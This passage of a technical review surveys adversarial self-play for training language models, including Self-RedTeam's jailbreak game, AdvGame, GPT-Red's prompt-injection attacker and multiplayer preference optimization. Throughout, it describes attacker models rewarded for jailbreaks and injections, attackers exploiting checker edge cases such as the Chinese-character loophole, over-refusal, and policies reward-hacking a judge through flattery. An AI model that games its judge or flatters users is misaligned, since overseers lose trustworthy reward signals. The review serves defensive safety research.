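2. The attacker reasons in private, then rewrites the request to make a failure more likely. A harmful request must stay harmful and a benign one benign.
3. The defender sees only the finished prompt. It also reasons in private before it responds.
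4. WildGuard, a classifier with 7 billion parameters, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.
5. Both roles receive their rewards, and a single update changes the weights they share. A KL penalty limits drift from the starting model.

The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless response and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a benign one. For both of these rewards, the attacker receives the negative of what the defender receives. Other rewards encourage both roles to follow the required format and the attacker to preserve the nature of the original request.

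The benign requests are there to stop the defender from refusing everything. Training also normalises rewards separately for each role, which the researchers found critical when one model learns from opposite rewards.

### What the safety theorem guarantees

Self-RedTeam includes a theorem about a simplified version of the game, in which the judge gives −1 to an unsafe response, between 0 and 1 to a safe one, and always 0 to a refusal. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium the defender responds safely to every possible prompt.

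The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gave an unsafe response to some prompt. The attacker could then send that prompt every time, and the defender would score −1. But the defender could switch to refusing everything, which guarantees it a score of 0. Since it would gain by switching, the original pair of strategies was not an equilibrium.

This argument treats the defender's response to each prompt as fixed, but a language model samples its responses, so the proof constrains only the average score for each prompt. If the best safe response to a prompt scores 1 and an unsafe response scores -1, a defender that gives the safe response 80% of the time and the unsafe one 20% of the time averages 0.6, and the attacker gains nothing by sending that prompt. The proof rules out unsafe responses entirely only for prompts where no safe response scores above 0, because any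 chance of an unsafe response would then make the average negative.

More importantly, "safe" in the theorem means only that the judge's score is not negative. Suppose the judge mistakes a harmful response for a helpful one and scores it 0.5. That response then earns the defender half a point more than refusing, so the theorem allows an equilibrium in which the defender gives it every time. The same problem arose with the flattering response H, where solving the game exactly made the policy do what the judge wrongly preferred.

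The training rewards give the defender less opportunity to gain from harmful answers that WildGuard misses. A refusal already earns the defender's maximum reward on a harmful prompt, so such an answer would earn less unless WildGuard also mistook it for a refusal.

### Results on five models

The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models, Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of Llama with its safety behaviour removed. The table shows results before and after training on difficult harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, on benign prompts that resemble attacks, and on AlpacaEval 2.0:

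| Model | Successful attacks | Benign prompts answered | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 21.1% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 33.4% → 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 36.9% → 38.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 24.7% → 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, safety removed | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 19.7% → 16.3% |

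Every model became much safer, but the game's contribution is less clear. Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on fixed prompts, with no live attacker. Compared with that training, using a live attacker lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak by a further 4 to 19 points for all five models. On DAN, a collection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), it made no difference or was slightly worse for every model except the Llama without safety behaviour. The attacker's starting requests also came from WildJailbreak, so part of the benefit may be specific to that dataset.

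The results in the table also depend on fine-tuning the model during the game on 30,000 examples of its own earlier answers to ordinary requests. These examples preserved the model's conversational ability but made it somewhat less safe. Without them, Qwen2.5-14B's AlpacaEval win rate fell from 38.1% to 21.0%, and the success rate of attacks on WildJailbreak fell from 37.2% to 27.2%.

The examples also reduced unnecessary refusals. Llama-3.1-8B answered 93.6% of the benign prompts with the examples, 85.2% without them, and 52.8% without either the examples or the private reasoning. When trained on fixed prompts without the examples, it answered 95.2%, so the live attacker seems to have made the defender more cautious.

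Liu and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that these gains are not just exploitation of WildGuard:

- They trained Qwen2.5-7B again with another classifier, Qwen3Guard, as the judge. WildGuard's own evaluation favoured this model over the one trained with WildGuard on most measures. If the original policy had been exploiting WildGuard heavily, we would expect the opposite.
- Attacks that adapt to the defender also succeeded less often under other judges. For Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of PAIR, which refines a prompt after seeing each response, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%.
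- Several benchmarks have predefined labels. This is the weakest argument, because the labels describe the prompts, and a classifier still has to decide whether the response is harmful or a refusal.

Together, these results are good evidence that the policies became safer in ways that several classifiers recognise, but they don't rule out errors that those classifiers share.

### Can refusing everything be an equilibrium?

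La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, point out that the theorem also allows a useless defender. Consider a game with one harmful prompt and one benign prompt. The table shows the defender's payoffs under the theorem's assumptions and under Self-RedTeam's training rewards, with each part of the reward worth one point:

| Defender's strategy | Theorem, harmful prompt | Theorem, benign prompt | Training, harmful prompt | Training, benign prompt |
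|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Refuse only the harmful prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Answer both | −1 | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Under the theorem's payoffs, an attacker that always sends the harmful prompt can do no better against a defender that refuses everything or against the ideal defender, which refuses only when necessary. Neither defender can improve its score by switching strategies, because both score 0 on the only prompt they receive. Both strategies are therefore equilibria, and the payoffs don't distinguish between them because the attacker never sends the benign prompt.

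Under the training rewards, refusing everything is no longer an equilibrium. The attacker would switch to the benign prompt, where the refusal earns 0, and the defender would then gain by answering. This works only if the judge, WildGuard, correctly separates benign prompts from harmful ones. If it mislabels a benign prompt as harmful, the defender earns more by refusing it.

The trained models did not come close to refusing everything, but two studies disagree about whether Self-RedTeam made them answer more or fewer harmless questions that sound dangerous. Using such questions from XSTest, Liu and colleagues found that it raised the share the three Qwen models answered, while La Malfa and colleagues found that it lowered the share by 1.6 to 2.8 points. The studies also differ on the original 3B model, which answered 87.2% in Liu and colleagues' tests and 96.0% in La Malfa and colleagues',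 so differences in testing procedure are larger than the effect in dispute.

### Do shared weights weaken the attack?

La Malfa and colleagues' other objection concerns the use of one model for both roles. Let θ be the shared weights and r the defender's reward. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each role adjusts the probability of its own text in proportion to its reward. The defender's update g_D and the attacker's update g_A are then

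g_D = E[r · ∇log π(y | x)] and g_A = −E[r · ∇log π(x)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The combined update is

g_D + g_A = E[r · (∇log π(y | x) − ∇log π(x))]

When the defence succeeds, r is positive, so the update makes the response more likely and the prompt less likely. When the attack succeeds, the signs reverse. (Each role must count only its own text. If both followed the full gradient of the average reward, through prompt and response alike, the two updates would cancel exactly, since one role's objective is the negative of the other's.)

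Two separate models would also learn to repeat successful attacks and drop failed ones. The difference is that with shared weights, training the defender also changes the prompts the attacker writes. A defender update of size η changes the attacker's average reward, through those prompts alone, by about

η · (g_A · g_D)

where the dot between g_A and g_D is the inner product of the two updates. If it is negative, learning to defend makes the model worse at attacking. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the two roles hold each other back in this way, and that the model settles into a "self-consistency" in which its attacks put little pressure on its defence.

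The derivation is inconclusive because the inner product could also be positive. Learning to recognise an attack might help a model write one. The formula also leaves out the separate instructions for the two roles, which allow one network to behave quite differently in each.

An alternative, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and trains two LoRA adapters, one for the attacker and one for the defender. Each adapter is a small set of additional weights, about 1% to 3% of the model's size. Updating the defender's adapter doesn't change the attacker's, so the interference term is zero.

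To compare the attackers, the researchers gave each 100 harmful requests to rewrite and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the response gave substantial harmful help:

| Attacker | Defender | Success, 3B models | Success, 7B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Original model | 18% | 9% |
| Separate adapters | Original model | 35% | 24% |
| Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapters | Self-RedTeam | 17% | 18% |

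The comparison against the original model is the most informative because both attackers faced the same opponent. The attacker with its own adapter succeeded about twice as often or more, which supports the claim that sharing weights weakens the attack. The cross-play results in the last two rows are weaker evidence for La Malfa and colleagues' other conclusion, that the Self-RedTeam defender is more permissive. Both players differ between those rows, so the stronger attacker could account for much of the gap.

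A stronger attacker did not always produce a safer defender. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the 3B model 72.1% of the time with separate adapters and 88.5% with Self-RedTeam. But Self-RedTeam had the lower attack success rate at 7B (72.6% against 75.6%) and at 14B (66.1% against 70.6%). Self-RedTeam trains all of the model's weights, while the adapters train far fewer parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the roles. The adapters were sometimes unstable, and some runs collapsed into repeated symbols.

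The effect on refusals at 7B is unclear because the study reports the adapter model's XSTest compliance as 88.4% in one table and 91.5% in another. The original model scored 91.2%.

### Separate models and a different payoff

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, a method from researchers at Meta. It trains the attacker and defender at the same time, as two separate, full language models.

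The game is also not zero-sum. Paulus and colleagues argue that an attacker paid the exact opposite of the defender's reward has too easy a task, because it can win by making the defender write gibberish. AdvGame instead pays the attacker for a specific mistake:

| Original request | Defender's aim | Attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflect, by offering safe, related information | Get the defender to comply |
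| Benign | Comply | Get the defender to deflect |

Gibberish is neither compliance nor deflection, so neither player benefits from it.

In each round, the attacker rewrites a request in two ways, and a judge rejects any version that changes the original meaning. The defender writes two responses to each remaining prompt, and the judge picks the better one. The judge then compares the two prompts by how well the winning response to each serves the attacker's aim. Both models learn from these comparisons with the DPO loss. To make training more stable, the prompts and responses come from versions of the models that use a running average of past weights.

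For Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o judging harmfulness in the safety tests, the results included:

| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| Arena-Hard score | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 |

Attacks that adapted to the defender also became much less effective against AdvGame. PAIR succeeded 45.0% of the time against the original model, 37.2% against Self-RedTeam and 7.2% against AdvGame. The exception was GCG, which uses the model's internal gradients and can produce unreadable text. It succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. This is not surprising, because AdvGame trains only on readable attacks.

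Llama-3.1-8B also became safer, but it answered only 69.9% of the benign WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98.8%. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to a weaker attacker that did not write enough difficult benign prompts. A defender trained on few such prompts has little opportunity to learn when caution is unnecessary.

These results don't show that separate weights explain AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam, because AdvGame also uses a different payoff, a larger judge and a different loss. A version of AdvGame that scored responses individually and used a more conventional reinforcement-learning algorithm performed closer to Self-RedTeam, with attack success rates of 14.9% on HarmBench and 22.3% on WildJailbreak.

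### Does comparing responses reduce reward hacking?

Paulus and colleagues expect pairwise verdicts to be harder to exploit than individual scores, because a judge only has to decide which of two responses is better. They still instruct the judge to score each response from 0 to 10, but it reads both before scoring either.

They tested this and other design choices by changing one at a time:

| Version of AdvGame | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Arena-Hard |
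|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.7% | 8.5% | 61.3 |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 61.8 |
| Judge scores each response separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 56.3 |
| No running average of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 60.6 |

With separate scores, both players earned higher rewards on validation prompts, but the defender did worse on the outside tests. Paulus and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, which we would expect to produce this pattern. However, they acknowledge that the two reward curves came from different judges, so the higher curve could reflect a more generous judge. Separate scores may also be less accurate, in which case the policy would learn less from them without exploiting anything. To tell these explanations apart, both judges would have to score both policies throughout training.

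The other ablations don't resolve this. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave higher rewards than one with 32 billion, but those curves have the same problem. With the more conventional algorithm, pairwise verdicts improved safety but lowered general usefulness so much that the researchers used separate scores for their main results. Removing the running average reduced safety more than changing the judge did, so a large decline can come from unstable training alone. The ablations are consistent with less reward hacking but don't establish it, and Paulus and colleagues say the advantage of pairwise judging may not always hold.

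Training the attacker mattered less than either of the other two choices. A defender that faced an attacker not trained to succeed was almost as safe on HarmBench, though about twice as vulnerable on WildJailbreak.

Pairwise verdicts also can't correct a mistake in the judge's instructions. AdvGame's judge gives a plain refusal a low score for deflection, even when the request is harmful. If people would prefer a short refusal to a long redirection, the defender learns the wrong behaviour even when the judge follows its instructions perfectly.

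### Setting tasks instead of attacks

The same kind of game can train general abilities. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) has one model play both Challenger and Solver. The Challenger writes tasks and the Solver tries to complete them. The Solver tries to maximise a reward and the Challenger tries to minimise it. The reward comes from either a check on the answer or a preference-based judge. This is meant to produce increasingly difficult tasks without training data.

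The Challenger could also lower the Solver's reward by writing incoherent tasks that nobody could do well, rather than usefully difficult ones, and the game could then collapse into nonsense. One way to prevent this is to reward both roles for the quality of the exchange. Suppose the Solver scores 0 on a nonsensical task and 0.3 on a hard but sensible one. Without a quality reward, the Challenger gets 0 for the nonsensical task and −0.3 for the sensible one, so training favours nonsense. If both roles also get 1 point for a sensible exchange and nothing for nonsense, the Challenger gets 0.7 for the sensible task. The game is then no longer zero-sum, and it depends on another judgement that the model could learn to exploit.

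Reliable checks exist for some tasks. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a general framework in which the reward comes from a verifier or from self-consistency, meaning agreement among the model's own answers. A verifier, such as a program that tests code, can add information that the model lacks, but self-consistency can't. If the Solver makes the same mistake in 70% of its answers, a majority vote rewards the mistake, and training makes it more common.

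### A game decided by a rule

Adversarial Taboo needs no learned judge, because a program can determine the winner by checking for a secret word. In the version that Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, the attacker knows the word and tries to get the defender to say it without realising. The attacker may not say the word. The defender wins by announcing the correct word, and loses if it says the word by accident or guesses wrong. If neither has won after five turns, the game is a tie.

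The models first learned to play by imitating games between copies of GPT-4. They then played against themselves with words from a list of 50,000, and training reinforced the winning side's moves. The process ran for three rounds, with ordinary instruction data mixed in to preserve general abilities. The table shows the average (geometric mean) over eight tests, mostly of reasoning:

| Stage | LLaMA-2-7B | Baichuan-2-13B |
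|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.2 | 54.2 |
| After imitating GPT-4 | 50.2 | 55.5 |
| Imitation, then instruction data only | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| Imitation, then three rounds of self-play | 52.6 | 56.8 |

Self-play therefore added about 1 point beyond what imitation and instruction data achieved. The gain was modest and the models are now old, but it did not come from persuading a judge. Self-play on two cooperative word games, Twenty Questions and Guess My City, left LLaMA-2-7B slightly below its original score. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Guess My City covers too narrow a range of topics.

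The rule prevents errors in deciding who won, but it doesn't measure whether the policy reasons well or treats people honestly. A player can win by misleading its opponent, and training rewards that as much as any other win. Cheng and colleagues warn that their models may have learned to cheat or bluff, but they did not test for this.

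## Do more opponents help?

Many of these games give the policy one opponent at a time. SPIN trains the model against a single earlier version of itself, and Self-RedTeam trains it against its current weights in another role. A policy trained this way only has to do well against that opponent, so it can lose skills it no longer needs. This is why, in the three-answer game, a policy that kept switching to the best reply to its latest version cycled forever. A defender can also forget how to resist an old attack once its attacker switches to a new one. Adversarial Reward Auditing protects against this with a replay buffer of past exploits. A more general remedy is to train against several opponents.

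### Replying to the whole past

In fictitious play, a player chooses the best reply to the average of everything its opponent has played so far. In self-play, those past opponents are the player's own earlier versions. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts with rock and, whenever its current move and another are equally good, switches to the other:

| Round | Best reply to the latest move | Best reply to all past moves |
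|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock |
| 2 | Paper | Paper |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors |
| 6 | Scissors | Scissors |
| 7 | Rock | Rock |

Before round 3, the player has played rock once and paper once. Paper beats rock and ties with paper, while scissors beats paper but loses to rock, so the player stays with paper. From round 4 onwards, it plays each move three times in a row. After 30 rounds, it has played rock 10 times, paper 11 times and scissors 9 times, close to the equilibrium of one third each.

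Replying only to the latest move also produces each move a third of the time, but only because rock-paper-scissors is symmetric. In the three-answer game it would also produce each answer a third of the time, which is not that game's equilibrium. Fictitious play finds the right mixture in both games. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that its average play converges to equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves. As with multiplicative weights, this guarantee does not cover the final policy.

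*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) tested similar schemes with neural networks. The networks played matches of ten throws and could remember the last three. Those trained against their latest copy learned to beat the previous version but cycled between beating and losing to older ones. When networks trained against random versions from their whole training history, later versions beat most of the earlier ones. Drawing opponents only from the more recent half of the history left the policy vulnerable to versions from the older half. These comparisons come from one training run per method, which the researchers describe as representative.

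Surprisingly, the saved versions from latest-copy training did slightly better as a group than those from full-history training. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the cycling quickly produced specialists in rock, in paper and in scissors, which together can form almost any strategy. A training run can therefore produce a strong collection of policies even if its last policy is easy to beat.

League training keeps a pool of varied opponents and a rule for choosing which of them the policy faces. The pool can simply be past and current versions of the policy. The system that reached superhuman level at the video game Dota 2 played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against earlier ones. AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II, also included "exploiters", trained only to find weaknesses in particular policies. Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO) plays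 every member of the pool against every other, uses the results to compute an equilibrium mixture of the members, and trains a new member against that mixture.

### A preference game with several players

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, extend the preference game to n players. Each player i has a policy πᵢ and tries to maximise

E[P(yᵢ beats the other n − 1 responses)] − τ · KL(πᵢ ‖ π₀)

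where yᵢ is its response and π₀ is the reference policy. Their model of group comparisons, the Plackett–Luce model, extends Bradley–Terry by giving each response a chance of exp r(yᵢ) divided by the sum of that quantity over all n responses. Three equally good responses each win a third of the time.

At a Nash equilibrium, all players use the same policy and none can gain by changing its own. The duality gap of a policy is the most that one player could gain by switching while the others keep using it. To approach equilibrium, the method, MNPO, generalises the multiplicative-weights update:

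new πᵢ(y) ∝ (geometric mean of πⱼ(y) over the other players) · exp(η · average win rate of y against the other players)

If all players share one judge, the average of their policies approaches equilibrium, with an error proportional to 1/√T after T exact updates.

But if the players also start out identical, this update keeps them identical. The geometric mean is then the current policy, and the average win rate is the win rate against that policy, so every step is the same as in the two-player game. Adding players can change the result only if their policies or judges differ.

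MNPO has two practical versions. The time-dependent version, TD-MNPO, uses earlier checkpoints (saved versions of the policy) as the other players. With a squared loss, training minimises

( log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − Σ λⱼ · log[πₜ₋ⱼ(y_w)/πₜ₋ⱼ(y_l)] − target )²

where y_w is the winning response, y_l the losing one, and λⱼ the weight on the checkpoint from j rounds ago. The current policy writes both responses. The older checkpoints write nothing and only affect where the new policy should end up.

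Suppose the current policy makes y_w four times as likely as y_l, the previous policy made them equally likely, and the target is log 2. With all the weight on the current policy, the new ratio should be 4 × 2 = 8. With a third of the weight on the previous policy, it should be 4^(2/3) × 2, or about 5. Including the previous policy slows the change, much as a KL penalty would, but does not expose the current policy to any new kinds of response.

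The heterogeneous version, HT-MNPO, trains several policies at once, each with its own reward model. Each policy generates its own pairs of responses, and its reward model determines which response in each pair is preferred. The other policies enter the loss as the checkpoints do in TD-MNPO. Because the policies are trained on different rewards, the game is no longer constant-sum and the convergence guarantee doesn't apply. Wu and colleagues instead look for a point where no player can gain much by changing its policy alone.

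### What the extra players added

The experiments trained Gemma-2-9B for three rounds. A reward model called ArmoRM judged the responses for TD-MNPO, and HT-MNPO added two others, Skywork-Reward-V2 and Athene-RM. GPT-5-mini then judged the trained policies:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
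| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| TD-MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |
| HT-MNPO, policy trained with ArmoRM | 57.6% | 50.9% | 7.52 |
| HT-MNPO, policy trained with Skywork | 56.0% | 50.3% | 7.40 |
| HT-MNPO, policy trained with Athene | 59.6% | 51.2% | 7.07 |

TD-MNPO beat INPO by 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 4.2 on Arena-Hard. It also led by 4.8 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and by 1.4 with GPT-4.1, so the result doesn't depend on one evaluator. The Arena-Hard gap is less impressive because Nan and colleagues' scores for similar methods varied so much between training runs.

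The comparison with INPO also varies more than the number of players. Wu and colleagues classify INPO as a three-player special case of their method, because its loss combines the current and reference policies. They searched over six values for each of two checkpoint weights and five values for the step size, but ran INPO with its published settings, so some of the lead may come from better tuning. Cyclic preferences cannot explain the lead, because ArmoRM is a reward model that scores each response separately, which rules out cycles.

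In a separate comparison, TD-MNPO's AlpacaEval win rate was 53.3% with one player, 54.3% with two, 57.3% with three and 57.4% with four. HT-MNPO also did better with three players than with two, by 1.8 to 3.9 points depending on the reward model. But adding a player to HT-MNPO also adds a reward model, so the gain could come from the extra reward model instead of the extra opponent.

None of these results measures exploitation directly, because Wu and colleagues do not report the training judge's scores alongside the outside scores. HT-MNPO would make that comparison easy, because the ArmoRM and Skywork reward models could score the policy trained with Athene after every round. The researchers acknowledge that the judge's accuracy limits how far the policy can improve, and that good responses become harder to tell apart as they all improve.

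### GPT-Red, one attacker against many defenders

The largest published game of this kind trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained alongside a population of defenders. Each round works as follows:

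1. The system picks a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker, and a single place where the attacker may insert text, such as one tool response.
2. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender, sees how it responds, and submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns zero reward.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task.
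6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In preliminary experiments with one defender, attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Adding defenders with different strengths gave the attacker an incentive to find weaknesses specific to each one. To check this, Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks that had beaten one defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer, so the attacker had learned more than a single attack that works on every defender.

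This is good evidence that more defenders produce more varied attacks, but the experiment kept the defenders frozen, so it does not show how much that variety helps them. A separate experiment with a smaller GPT-5 model compared three kinds of attacker: a frozen model that submitted its attack without testing it, a frozen model that could test and refine its attacks, and a model trained by self-play. The defender improved fastest and ended up most robust against the trained attacker. This result supports training the attacker, but gives little evidence about how many opponents to use.

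OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the finished attacker generated prompt injections to train GPT-5.6, the company's newest model at the time, which had not been a player in this game. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and held out all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests, and 89% in the best case.

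Other tests gave better results. In scenarios from a public red-teaming competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from that competition, after a person corrected one response that the grader had wrongly marked as a failure. OpenAI reports a failure rate of 0.05% for GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in a chat message instead of outside content. Results against the strongest held-out attacks were much worse, so these figures don't measure protection against attacks in general.

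OpenAI also reports that the training did not affect normal capabilities or make the model refuse more legitimate requests. But GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many ways besides its exposure to GPT-Red, so comparisons between releases can't isolate the effect of this training.

### Stopping the attacker from cheating

An attacker model rewarded only for success will also use invalid attacks. Suppose a valid attack works 5% of the time, while rewriting a part of the system that no real outsider could reach works 90% of the time. Without a validity check, GPT-Red would learn the second method. Giving invalid attacks zero reward makes the valid attack the better choice.

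Some of the checks are programs and others are language models. They can require an attack to have the right format for a tool response and stay within a length limit. For some tasks, a program also decides who won, for example by checking whether the defender revealed a secret PIN. Such a check is harder to fool than a learned judge's general impression. The defender must also complete its original task, so it can't win by ignoring everything it reads.

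Part of the training instead rewards GPT-Red for getting a model to give harmful answers despite its safety training. A language model scores those answers by how close they come to the most harmful possible answer. Wallace and colleagues added two filters here. One rejects prompts that already contain the harmful content and only ask for a superficial change, such as a translation. The other rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

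These defences did not remove every error. In one task, the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols and pictograms, but the checking program wrongly counted Chinese characters as violations, so the attacker could win by asking for a reply in Chinese. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited such edge cases, and one of their test sets consists of attacks that use ambiguity in the task or the reward. A better score on that set could mean that the defender has become more robust, that it has learned the checking program's mistakes, or both.

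### Three opponents and one mistaken judge

More defenders would not have fixed the Chinese-character error, because the same program would have penalised them all. More opponents widen the range of behaviour a game tests, but if one judge decides every result, its errors affect every opponent.

The flattering response H, which beats an honest response 60% of the time under the judge but only 20% under true preference, shows this in numbers. Suppose the policy faces three of its own checkpoints, which never flatter, flatter half the time, and always flatter:

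| Opponent | H wins, judge | Honest response wins, judge | H wins, people | Honest response wins, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flatters | 60% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Flatters half the time | 55% | 45% | 35% | 65% |
| Always flatters | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Average | 55% | 45% | 35% | 65% |

Under the judge, H keeps its 10-point lead from the two-player game, so no mixture of these opponents makes honesty the higher-scoring strategy. Averaging over opponents removes quirks that matter against only one of them, but the judge's bias toward flattery affects every row.

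### Judges with different mistakes

Suppose three policies train together, as in HT-MNPO, and each has its own judge. Judge 1 still picks H over an honest response 60% of the time, but judges 2 and 3 match human preferences and pick it 20% of the time. H's lead in win rate is +0.1 under judge 1 and −0.3 under the other two.

In MNPO's exact update, the log-odds of H in one policy become the average of the other two policies' log-odds, plus η times H's lead under that policy's own judge. With η = 1 and H starting at 1% of responses in every policy, the shares are:

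| Round | Policy 1 (mistaken judge) | Policies 2 and 3 (accurate judges) | All policies, if every judge made judge 1's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.10% | 0.74% | 1.10% |
| 2 | 0.82% | 0.67% | 1.22% |
| 10 | 0.23% | 0.17% | 2.67% |

Policy 1 briefly flatters more, but the other policies then reduce its flattery, even though its own judge keeps rewarding it. If all three judges make the same mistake, flattery grows in every policy exactly as it would with a single player.

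This improvement comes from the judges and doesn't require several policies. H's average lead across the three judges is (0.1 − 0.3 − 0.3)/3, or about −0.17. A single policy trained on the average of their verdicts would give H 0.19% of the time after ten rounds, which is between the figures for policy 1 and the other two. So in this example, the three-policy game offers no advantage over averaging the judges.

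Averaging also lets one very confident judge outweigh two that are right. If judge 1 picked H 95% of the time and the other two picked it 40% of the time, the average lead would be about +0.08 and flattery would spread. A majority vote would prevent this if each judge cast one vote for the response it rated more likely to win.

A majority vote helps less when the judges often make the same mistakes. If each of three judges misses 10% of possible exploits and their errors are independent, the majority misses 2.8%. If half of each judge's errors are shared by all three, the majority misses nearly 6%, and adding more judges with the same shared errors can't bring the figure below 5%. Even with independent errors, training will search for the remaining exploits, which are harder to find when there are fewer of them, but finding one is enough for the policy to exploit the reward.

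Judges from different developers may still share errors if they learned from similar data or started from the same model. At least two of HT-MNPO's three reward models are based on Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues did not measure how often the three overrated the same responses, so we can't tell from their results how independent the judges were.

### What a larger pool costs

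Past checkpoints can require fairly little storage and compute. A 9-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up about 18 gigabytes. TD-MNPO uses only each checkpoint's probabilities for the two responses in a training pair, and since the checkpoints don't change, a developer can calculate these once and then remove the checkpoint from the GPU's memory. HT-MNPO takes more compute because it trains every policy. Training three players takes about three times as much training and sampling as one, plus three reward models.

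Playing every member of a pool against every other takes even more compute. A pool of 100 checkpoints has 4,950 pairings, so at 30 games per pairing, the number Hernandez and colleagues used, it would need 148,500 games. That is manageable for rock-paper-scissors, but each comparison in a preference game needs two full responses and a judge's verdict.

Pools can also be hard to tune. In their PSRO experiments, Hernandez and colleagues added a new policy once it won a set share of its recent games. With a threshold of 70% over 30 games, the pool grew to 294 policies and training took more than 36 hours. At 75%, the pool grew to 139 policies in less than two hours, and at 85% no new policy qualified. MNPO's pools are far smaller, but its checkpoint weights still need tuning, and adding a fourth player improved the AlpacaEval result by only 0.15 points.
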